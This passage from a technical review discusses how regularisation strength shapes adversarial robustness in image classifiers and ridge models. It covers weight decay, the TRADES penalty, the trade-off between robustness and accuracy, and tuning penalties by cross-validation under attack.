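*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a small error under attack on new data, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack radius. The declines that Yan and colleagues measured suggest that real photographs and larger transformers often don't meet these conditions.

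Very long training without attacks is not a substitute for training with them. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that ordinary networks became robust long after they had fitted their training data. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reproduced the effect on handwritten digits and traced it to the Adam optimiser, whose gradient scaling made the updates too large. The residual networks in the paper's tests did not become robust at all.

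### Sensitivity to weight decay

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, so λ here corresponds to λ/2 in the ridge formulas. In the simplest case, each update shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ.

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed that published defences used three different values of λ, often without comment. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each value, keeping everything else the same, and selected the epoch with the best robust accuracy under PGD.

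| Weight decay λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Raising the weight decay λ fivefold added about seven points of robust accuracy under PGD and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. That gain can be larger than the improvement from a new defence, so comparisons between methods with different weight decay are unreliable. Clean accuracy varies so little in this range that it is nearly useless for choosing λ.

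With a smaller λ, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Early stopping did not remove the difference in the table, which already uses each network's best epoch. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting could begin, λ = 0.0005 still gave the highest robust accuracy.

These results can be reconciled with the poor performance of weight penalties in the experiments by Rice and colleagues. Their figure of 44.8% is for the end of training, and the same penalty reached 53.6% at its best epoch. They also increased λ tenfold at each step, so their search was too coarse to detect differences like those in the table. Weight decay works best when combined with early stopping.

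Increasing weight decay improves robustness only up to a point. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, tested a wide range of values on a 28-layer network and found the best robust accuracy at λ = 0.00089. Smaller values led to robust overfitting, while larger values prevented it but made the network fit even its training images poorly. Error was therefore lowest at an intermediate value, as in the familiar U-shaped curve, although robust overfitting was still visible there.

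It is less clear why weight decay helps in a network than in ridge regression. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) find in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slows the growth of *sharpness*, a measure of how strongly the loss curves as the weights change, in ordinary training. SAM also favours flatter regions of the loss, so the two methods may work partly in the same way, but Saether and colleagues did not study adversarial training.

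### Weight decay that adjusts itself

With a fixed λ, the balance between fitting the data and shrinking the weights shifts during training, because the gradient of the loss changes in size. Ghiasi and colleagues keep the balance constant by resetting λ at every update:

λ = c × (length of the loss gradient) / (length of the weight vector).

The shrinking part of the update is then always c times as long as the fitting part. On CIFAR-10, c is 0.022. If the gradient has length 0.4 and the weights have length 10, λ is 0.00088, close to the best fixed value. If the gradient later falls to 0.1, λ falls to 0.00022. To avoid sudden jumps, the method averages each new value of λ with earlier ones, giving the new value a weight of 0.9.

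Under a fixed λ, the pull towards zero weakens as the weights get smaller. Under the adaptive rule it depends only on the gradient, so it can make the weights much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the final weight vector had length 7.1, compared with 35.6 for the best fixed λ. Accuracy improved on both clean and attacked images:

| Data | Clean accuracy, fixed λ | Clean accuracy, adaptive λ | AutoAttack accuracy, fixed λ | AutoAttack accuracy, adaptive λ |
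|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |

The comparison on CIFAR-10 probably overstates the adaptive rule's advantage. With a fixed λ of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with a much smaller 18-layer network and 52.2% with their 34-layer one. The figures are not directly comparable, because the training schedules differ and Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images. Still, a fixed λ with a well-chosen schedule can match or exceed the adaptive result. The adaptive rule also still requires a search, over the constant c instead of λ.

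## The TRADES weight and the accuracy cost of robustness

Weight decay affects a network's predictions only indirectly, by shrinking its weights. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, penalises changes in the predictions themselves when inputs are perturbed, and a single coefficient on this penalty controls how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which is still a standard baseline. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable.

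### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean input, in which case the attacker need not do anything. Or it may classify the clean input correctly but give a different answer somewhere within the radius ε. The share of inputs that fail in the first way is the *natural error*, and the share that fail in the second way is the *boundary error*. No input belongs to both groups, so

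robust error = natural error + boundary error

for every classifier and every data set. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reducing natural error increases boundary error. The input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates from one stripe of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the classifier that follows the stripes.

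### The training loss

Both errors are counts of mistakes, which do not change smoothly as the network's weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise them directly. TRADES replaces each count with a smooth loss and minimises the average over the training inputs of

L(f(x), y) + λ × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and the maximum is over all x′ within ε of x. The first term is the ordinary training loss on the clean input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the prediction away from the clean one. The weight λ is the penalty in this method. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so a large λ in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

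With two classes, the average loss in the second term is at least the boundary error. Let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. If an attacker can change the class, then f(x)f(x′) is zero or negative for some x′ within reach, and the smooth loss of that product is at least 1. For all other inputs the loss is at least zero. A similar bound links the first term to natural error after a transformation. Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound of this kind can be tighter for all data distributions at once. On the easy task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, their bound was within 0.7 percentage points of the true value, but it can be looser on harder data. In practice they leave out the transformation and use λ to compensate, which is one reason λ needs tuning.

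Comparing two networks that classify a photograph as cat or dog shows what the weight does. An attack lowers the probability of the correct answer, cat, to 0.6 in both. The change in prediction is measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as is common in later work. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree.

| | Confident network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat, clean image | 0.9 | 0.7 |
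| Loss on the clean image | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Change under attack | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Total at λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Total at λ = 6 | 1.46 | 0.49 |

The confident network has the lower TRADES loss when the weight λ is 1, and the cautious one does when λ is 6. At λ = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. As λ grows without limit, the best solution approaches a constant prediction, like the zero predictor in linear regression.

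TRADES trains much like standard adversarial training, but it searches for the shift that changes the prediction most, not the one that most raises the loss against the label. This change and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search starts from a copy with a little random noise. Unlike TRADES, standard adversarial training has no separate term for clean accuracy. The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so unlabelled images can also contribute to it.

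### The original sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten weights between 0.1 and 5. They used a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. The last column below is the accuracy if an attacker targets half of the images.

| Weight λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Average of the two accuracies |
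|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% | 66.2% |

Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest weight, so this sweep did not reach a peak, but the gains had become small. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points, which is about as large as the reported variation in the measurement, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

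The average of the two accuracies peaks inside the range, at a weight of 2 or 3. If the attacker targets only a quarter of the images, weights between 0.2 and 1 do about equally well and larger ones do worse. As in linear regression, the best penalty depends on how often attacks occur. An analyst who looks only at robust accuracy will choose too large a weight unless every input is attacked.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1, the same change in λ raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. On CIFAR-10, with a larger, 34-layer network, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%. Natural error therefore rose by 3.7 points, while boundary error fell by 11.2.

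### Does robust accuracy peak inside the range?

Later experiments used related penalties, larger weights and often the stronger AutoAttack. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, train a small guide network together with a 34-layer target network. One weight, α, penalises the difference between the guide's prediction on a clean image and the target's prediction on the attacked image. On CIFAR-10 they found the following, with their other weight held at 1:

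| Weight α | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.35% | 53.85% | 52.80% |
| 20 | 86.48% | 55.74% | 53.52% |
| 30 | 85.87% | 56.50% | 53.87% |

Clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points as the weight rises in Liu and colleagues' table, although they write that both clean and robust accuracy increase. Robust accuracy rises by 2.7 points under PGD but by only 1.1 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The results vary less than in the TRADES sweep, partly because the loss includes a squared difference between the same two predictions at every α, including α = 0.

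Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, did find a peak when they varied the weights of four methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was highest at a weight of about 6 to 8 for TRADES and for MART, a related method that penalises changes more heavily on images the network classifies poorly. The best weight was only about 1 to 3 for their own method, RAAT, and a fourth method, both of which also compare different altered versions of the same image. They suggest that these comparisons restrain the network more strongly, so the same weight has a greater effect. A good weight for one method is therefore not a safe default for another. The 2019 sweep stopped at 5, just below the best range they found for TRADES.

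In other sweeps too, a larger weight eventually stops helping, although the decline can be slight or sudden. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a further penalty to TRADES and reports that AutoAttack accuracy rose with that penalty's weight, then slipped at 5, the largest value. Accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, stayed roughly level, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the peak. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), which trains against several kinds of attack at once, the gains on CIFAR-10 levelled off when the weight on robustness passed 8/9, and clean accuracy fell.

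*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports the sharpest decline in accuracy. It applies a TRADES-like penalty to each network in a group, and a router divides the inputs among them.

| Weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 65.9% |
| 6 | 77.8% | 69.1% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

At a weight of 9, the penalty dominates the loss and the model does no better than random guessing among the ten classes. The loss adds up the penalties of all the members, so a weight of 9 has a stronger effect here than the same weight in ordinary TRADES. A large penalty does not have to cause this collapse, because a classifier picks the most probable class however narrow its lead, and a network with nearly constant probabilities could still be accurate. Training did not produce such a network in this experiment.

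Increasing a regularisation weight does not always trade clean accuracy for robustness. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) varies the weight of a penalty on the evidence a network assigns to each class. The network uses this evidence to estimate its uncertainty. Larger weights tended to favour accuracy on clean and corrupted images, while accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate weights.

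### How large is the cost now?

A sweep compares a method with itself at different weights. To measure the full loss of accuracy from robustness, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust models date from 2018 to 2024 and come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack.

| Data and attack radius | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same architecture |
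|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The gaps are in clean accuracy, and the last column includes only robust models for which Bunzel had a published figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. That column better measures how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. On ImageNet, one robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points. But the ImageNet reference figures come from the original training recipes, and later improvements to ordinary training could account for a lead that small.

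The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its natural error is 6.4% and its boundary error is 18.3%, so the attack adds far more errors than the model makes on clean images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. A hybrid of a robust and a non-robust classifier comes closest to that, at 95.2%.

Across models, higher robust accuracy often accompanies higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. Within a given method, raising λ trades one accuracy for the other, but changing the network, data or method can improve both. The trade-off seen when sweeping λ therefore does not show that the whole gap is unavoidable.

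### Is the cost in the data distribution?

One explanation is that some patterns in the data are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to reverse. Tsipras and colleagues argued this in 2019 with a constructed classification problem. Suppose one strong input, equal to 1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. A hundred weak inputs each have variance 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the label. The attacker can shift every input by 0.4, which reverses the means of the weak inputs but cannot change the sign of the strong one.

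| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of all inputs for clean data | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Sign of the strong input only | 95% | 95% |

More data would not change these figures, because both assume that the analyst already knows the distribution. The robust classifier loses 4.2 points because it has to ignore real evidence.

Dobriban and colleagues studied normally distributed classes and found that the trade-off grows when one class is more common than the other. For example, suppose 80% of cases belong to the common class, and a single input has variance 1 in both classes, with a mean of −1 in the common class and 1 in the rare one. The best boundary for clean inputs is at 0.69. An attack of radius 0.5 brings the classes closer together, so the best boundary moves to 1.39, which favours the common class more. This move lowers robust error from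 20.8% to 18.6% but raises clean error from 11.2% to 13.7%. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary is at zero with or without the attack, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

Theory from October 2026 extends this explanation. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. For uncorrelated inputs, the best classifier under a Euclidean attack, among classifiers of any kind, gives input j the weight

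μⱼ / (variance of input j + τ).

The number τ is zero without an attack, increases with the radius, and enters the formula just as a ridge penalty would. Without an attack, the classifier relies heavily on inputs with little variance, even if their means differ only slightly. A larger τ shifts the emphasis to inputs whose means differ a lot.

Suppose two inputs have means of 1 and 0.3 in the first class and variances of 1 and 0.04. For an attack of radius 0.5, τ is 0.7.

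| Classifier | Ratio of second weight to first | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 7.5 | 96.4% | 38.4% |
| Best under attack | 0.69 | 88.4% | 72.4% |

There would be no trade-off if the variances were equal, as in the classification problem that Mehrabi and colleagues studied. Kumano proves that the trade-off can persist with unlimited data, as it does in linear regression. The proof concerns *linear transformers*, simplified networks that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input. Ordinary training makes these networks as robust as possible when μ lies along directions of equal variance. Otherwise they stay less robust than the best classifier, however much data they receive.

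He also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to distinguish between pairs of image classes they had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. These experiments confirm that the loss of clean accuracy varies between data sets, but they cannot show whether it is unavoidable or caused by limited data.

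A second result from October 2026 puts an upper limit on the accuracy lost to robustness. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow classifiers of any shape and compare the best one under attack with the best one on clean inputs. The distance between their boundaries is at most of order ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. Near the clean boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so predicting the less likely one there adds little error. If the boundary moves by a small distance, the extra clean error is of the order of that distance squared.

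The two results are compatible. In the two-input example, the best robust classifier loses 8 points of clean accuracy at an attack radius of 0.5 but only about 0.05 points at a radius of 0.05, so the loss shrinks much faster than the radius. The bound does not apply to the stripes example because the stripes become narrower as ε shrinks, whereas Morris and colleagues keep the data distribution fixed.

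We can't tell from their bound whether 8/255 is a small radius for photographs. Its constants depend on the unknown distribution, and the version for finite data may need as many as 1/ε^(3d) cases, where d is the number of inputs. For ε = 0.1, that is a million cases with two inputs and 10³⁰ with ten, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, one for each pixel value.

### Is the cost due to limited data?

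Raghunathan and colleagues argued in 2020 that robust training can lose accuracy even if the true pattern is both accurate and robust. Adding perturbed copies of the training inputs, all with correct labels, forces the model to fit more points. With few data, the simplest function through those points may be further from the true pattern elsewhere than the simplest function through the original ones. With unlimited data, the true pattern fits everything and the problem disappears. To reduce the loss, they used an ordinary classifier to label extra images and trained the robust model on these as well, which recovered much of the lost accuracy in their experiments.

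Recent theory supports the claim that robust learning needs more data. In the model Kumano studies, getting within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error requires one labelled example for clean inputs but a number of order √d under attack, where d is the number of input values. For 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55. Wang and colleagues prove for a similar model that about √d unlabelled examples can close a gap between theoretical limits on standard and robust error. But the lowest possible error in Kumano's comparison differs between the two tasks. The extra examples bring the trained classifier close to the best robust one, which may be less accurate on clean inputs than the best ordinary classifier.

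The benchmark figures fit this explanation too. The gap to an ordinary network of the same architecture is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 500. This comparison is only suggestive, because CIFAR-100's classes are also more alike. The gain that Rice and colleagues got from extra images is more direct evidence. But experiments with much larger synthetic data sets suggest that extra data helps only up to a point, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

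That last finding is relevant to the main disagreement between the two explanations. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an attack leaves the correct answer unchanged and recoverable. In Kumano's model, the classes overlap, and a shift can make the wrong class more likely. If attacks of size 8/255 sometimes do this to photographs, no amount of data will recover all the accuracy lost to robustness.

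### Are the training methods to blame?

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in standard data sets and found them to be well over twice the usual attack radius ε. Balls of radius ε around images of different classes therefore don't overlap, so a classifier that gives every point in a ball the label of the image at its centre has perfect clean and robust accuracy on those images. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing training methods fail to find such a classifier that also works on new images.

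Their measurement rules out a conflict among the images they checked, but it does not show that a classifier could learn the right boundaries from 50,000 of them. The balls around the training images cover only a tiny part of the space, and the method has to extrapolate to the rest. It is therefore hard to tell whether the loss of accuracy comes from poor methods or too little data. A better test is whether a new method improves both clean and robust accuracy with the same data and network.

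Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much an attack changes the raw outputs of an adversarially trained network. The outputs changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. So the network had already learned to give steady outputs on the images it got wrong, but the class boundary lay too close to them. A larger TRADES weight pushes for still steadier outputs, which would not move the boundary to a better place. Wang and Liu's method, RPAT, instead encourages the outputs to change in proportion to the input perturbation.

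Wang and colleagues looked at images so close to the boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius could fool the network. Using a weaker attack on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. RAAT combines this with the penalty on altered versions described above. The results below are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
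|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| Standard adversarial training with RPAT | 83.2% | 48.0% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| TRADES with RPAT | 80.0% | 47.5% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

RAAT is 4 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and slightly more robust, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost with TRADES here is due to the method. But an ordinary network of this kind reaches about 93%, and RAAT recovers only 0.8 of the 10 points lost with standard adversarial training. On a larger, 28-layer network, RAAT is only 0.05 points more accurate on clean images than standard adversarial training, and TRADES is marginally more robust than RAAT.

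*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives a different loss from guarantees that link the training loss to the true error for the kind of model in use. This loss beat TRADES on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy in every setting tested. On CIFAR-100 with a 70-layer network, clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher and AutoAttack accuracy 1.1 higher.

New methods with the same data and network have so far changed clean and robust accuracy by a few points at most, but the overall gains since 2019 are larger. Between the 34-layer TRADES network of 2019 and the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 93.6% and robust accuracy from 56.6% to 75.3%, even though the later robust accuracy was measured against a stronger attack. No change in λ could have produced both gains, so at least 8.7 points of the clean accuracy that TRADES lacked in 2019 were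 not a necessary result of its robustness. The later model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, and none of these studies can show how much of that gap comes from the data distribution.

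## Choosing the penalty on held-out data

The formulas for the best penalty depend on the label noise and the length of the true coefficient vector, which analysts rarely know. They therefore usually fit the model at several penalties and compare the errors on held-out data. If new inputs will be noisy or attacked, those errors have to be measured under the same noise or attack.

### The procedure

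1. State the disturbance expected in use: random or adversarial, its size and norm, how often it occurs and, for an attack, what the attacker knows.
2. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
3. Fit the model to the training set at each penalty on a grid, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
4. Apply the stated disturbance to the validation cases and score each fit on them.
5. Choose a penalty from the scores, using a rule fixed in advance.
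6. Refit on the training and validation sets together, and report both standard risk and perturbed risk on the test set.

The test set has to stay untouched until the last step, because the lowest of many validation scores is partly due to luck and so understates the risk. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned their image classifiers on 12,000 validation images and kept separate test sets of 10,000 and 26,000.

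The first step needs to specify the type of attack as well as its radius. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with weight decay between 0.000001 and 0.01, then tested them against transfer and query attacks, both with a radius of 8/255. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker finds shifts that fool a substitute model and uses them on the target. In a *query attack*, the attacker sends altered images to the target itself and observes its outputs. Lower weight decay helped against transfer attacks, while higher weight decay tended to help against query attacks, though sometimes only slightly. They argue that higher weight decay makes a model smoother, so it takes a larger shift to fool, but also makes it more like the attacker's substitute, which is usually smooth.

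### Cross-validation

A single validation set wastes data when cases are scarce. *K-fold cross-validation* divides the n cases into K groups, or folds, and fits the model K times, leaving out a different fold each time. Let w₍₋ᵢ₎ be the coefficients fitted without the fold that contains case i. The score is

CV(λ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w₍₋ᵢ₎·xᵢ)².

Each cross-validation fit uses fewer cases than the final model, so the penalty that is best for those fits is slightly too high for the final model. With five folds, V in the ridge example rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the best penalty for noise of variance 0.25 rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Using the higher penalty in the final model increases its risk by only 0.001.

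*Leave-one-out* cross-validation makes every case its own fold. For ridge regression this does not require n fits, because

yᵢ − w₍₋ᵢ₎·xᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where rᵢ is the residual from the fit to all the data. The number hᵢ, called the leverage, is the rate at which the model's prediction for case i changes when yᵢ changes. In terms of the table of inputs X, it equals xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹xᵢ. A case with a residual of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.25 has a leave-one-out error of 0.4. (The identity is exact if the penalty on the sum of squared errors, nλ, stays the same when a case drops out.)

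*Generalised cross-validation* replaces each leverage with the average leverage:

GCV(λ) = (mean of rᵢ²) / (1 − D/n)², where D = Σ hᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼ/(γⱼ + λ).

Here γⱼ is again the variance of the inputs along principal direction j. The effective number of coefficients, D, falls from d towards zero as the penalty grows. The formula corrects the training error for the model's ability to fit noise.

As *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) notes, earlier work proved that this score converges to the true prediction risk uniformly over a range of penalties, including zero and certain negative values. The method can therefore detect when the best penalty is zero or negative, if the grid includes such values. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) concerns the same property when the linear model is misspecified. These guarantees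 are for standard risk.

### Adding the disturbance to the score

For a linear model, an analyst can compute the perturbed score without simulating noise. Random noise with variance τ² in each input adds τ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error of every case, so the score is the ordinary validation error plus τ²‖w‖². If the noise variance differs between inputs, the added term is Σⱼ τⱼ²wⱼ². Simulating the noise would give the same score on average, but with extra sampling error.

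In the ridge example, with 20 inputs, 100 cases and τ² = 0.25, the expected scores are:

| Penalty λ | Training error | Effective coefficients D | GCV | GCV + τ²‖w‖² | True perturbed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 20 | 1.250 | 1.550 | 1.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 16.7 | 1.200 | 1.408 | 1.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 13.3 | 1.243 | 1.376 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 10 | 1.358 | 1.433 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 6.7 | 1.531 | 1.564 | 1.500 |

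The generalised cross-validation (GCV) score alone is lowest at a penalty of 0.2, which is best for clean inputs. Adding the noise term moves the minimum to about 0.44. The true optimum for perturbed inputs is 0.5, but using 0.44 instead adds only 0.001 to the risk.

For an adversary, the dual form of the worst-case loss gives the score directly. It is the average over validation cases of

(|rᵢ| + ε × the dual norm of w)².

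Suppose one model has coefficients of length 1 and validation residuals of 0.5 and −1, while a more heavily shrunk model has length 0.5 and residuals of 0.7 and −1.1. On clean inputs the first model has the lower mean squared error, 0.63 compared with 0.85. Under a Euclidean attack with ε = 0.5, the mean squared errors rise to 1.63 and 1.36, so the second model is better. GCV alone cannot give the error under attack, which depends on the size of each residual as well as their mean square. Leave-one-out errors can replace the validation residuals in this calculation.

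Most nonlinear models need simulation. Levene and Harris draw the noise repeatedly, calculate the network's mean squared error each time, and report the 95th percentile. They leave categorical features alone and round the perturbed values of whole-number features. Repeating this at many noise levels gives a curve of error against noise level. An analyst unsure of τ² could draw one curve for each penalty and see at which noise level the preferred penalty changes.

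For kernel models, the worst-case loss has a simple formula if the adversary shifts the features that the kernel derives from an input. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) show that this loss is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where δ is the radius in feature space and ‖f‖ takes the place of the coefficient length. This loss is never less than the loss under the corresponding shifts of the input, so it can serve as a cautious score on held-out data as well as a training objective.

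The table gives R², the share of the label's variance that a model explains, for several models tested on the Abalone data. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average label. The attack in the last column can change every input by up to 0.1.

| Method | R² without attack | R² under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, λ from ordinary cross-validation | 0.57 | −0.16 |
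| Adversarial training, radius proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training, feature radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training, feature radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Clean data give no reason to prefer the second model to the first, although the two models differ greatly under attack. The models in the table differ in training method as well as in how the method's strength was set, so the table does not show how much kernel ridge would gain from choosing λ under attack.

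### Why a weak validation attack misleads

A weak attack overstates robustness more for some networks than for others, so it can rank them in the wrong order. A search over many settings tends to favour those for which the overstatement is large.

Pang and colleagues tried a variant of adversarial training that stops each search for a damaging shift early. Compared with the standard version, it raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0% under AutoAttack but only from 53.6% to 53.2% under 10-step PGD, so the trade-off looked more favourable under PGD.

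Much larger errors are possible. Yadav and colleagues attacked a random feature classifier, a fast approximation to a kernel machine, on images of handwritten Japanese characters. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 84.6% under PGD but 30.1% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them directly. The model's gradients were a poor guide to damaging shifts, a problem called *gradient masking*. An analyst who validated with PGD would have seen accuracy fall about five points from its clean value of 89.4% and might have decided against a stronger penalty.

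PGD is sometimes a stronger attack than SPSA. A similar classifier with a different kernel, trained on images of clothing, was 42.9% accurate under PGD and 49.2% accurate under SPSA. A safer validation score counts a case as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack tried.

Running several strong attacks at every point of a grid takes a lot of computation, so researchers use shortcuts. Ghiasi and colleagues trained with a 7-step attack but scored the validation images after each epoch with a 3-step attack. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) saved time on training instead. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, they found that results from faster adversarial training, such as training with a single-step attack, correlated highly with results from slower adversarial training. Using the faster runs to guide the search for good settings made it up to 2.1 times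 as efficient. An analyst can use either shortcut to eliminate poor settings and then rescore the few that remain with a strong attack.

### The cost of planning for the wrong disturbance

An analyst also has to guess how large the disturbance will be. In the ridge example, the true noise variance is 0.25. The table shows the effect of assuming a different variance and choosing the best penalty for it.

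| Planned τ² | Penalty λ | Total excess risk | Cost of the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.342 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.352 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.427 | 0.094 |

Setting the penalty for half or twice the true noise variance raises the risk less than ignoring the noise does. Setting it for four times the true variance raises the risk more than twice as much as ignoring the noise does.

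These costs are small near the optimum because the bottom of the curve is flat. At the lowest point, the increase in squared bias from a slightly larger penalty exactly offsets the fall in variance and perturbation error. Moving away from it costs

(B + V)(1 + τ²)(s − s\*)²,

where s is the factor by which ridge multiplies the coefficients and s\* is its best value. Halving the mistake in s therefore cuts the cost to a quarter. In the example, every penalty between 0.30 and 0.78 gives an excess risk within 5% of the minimum.

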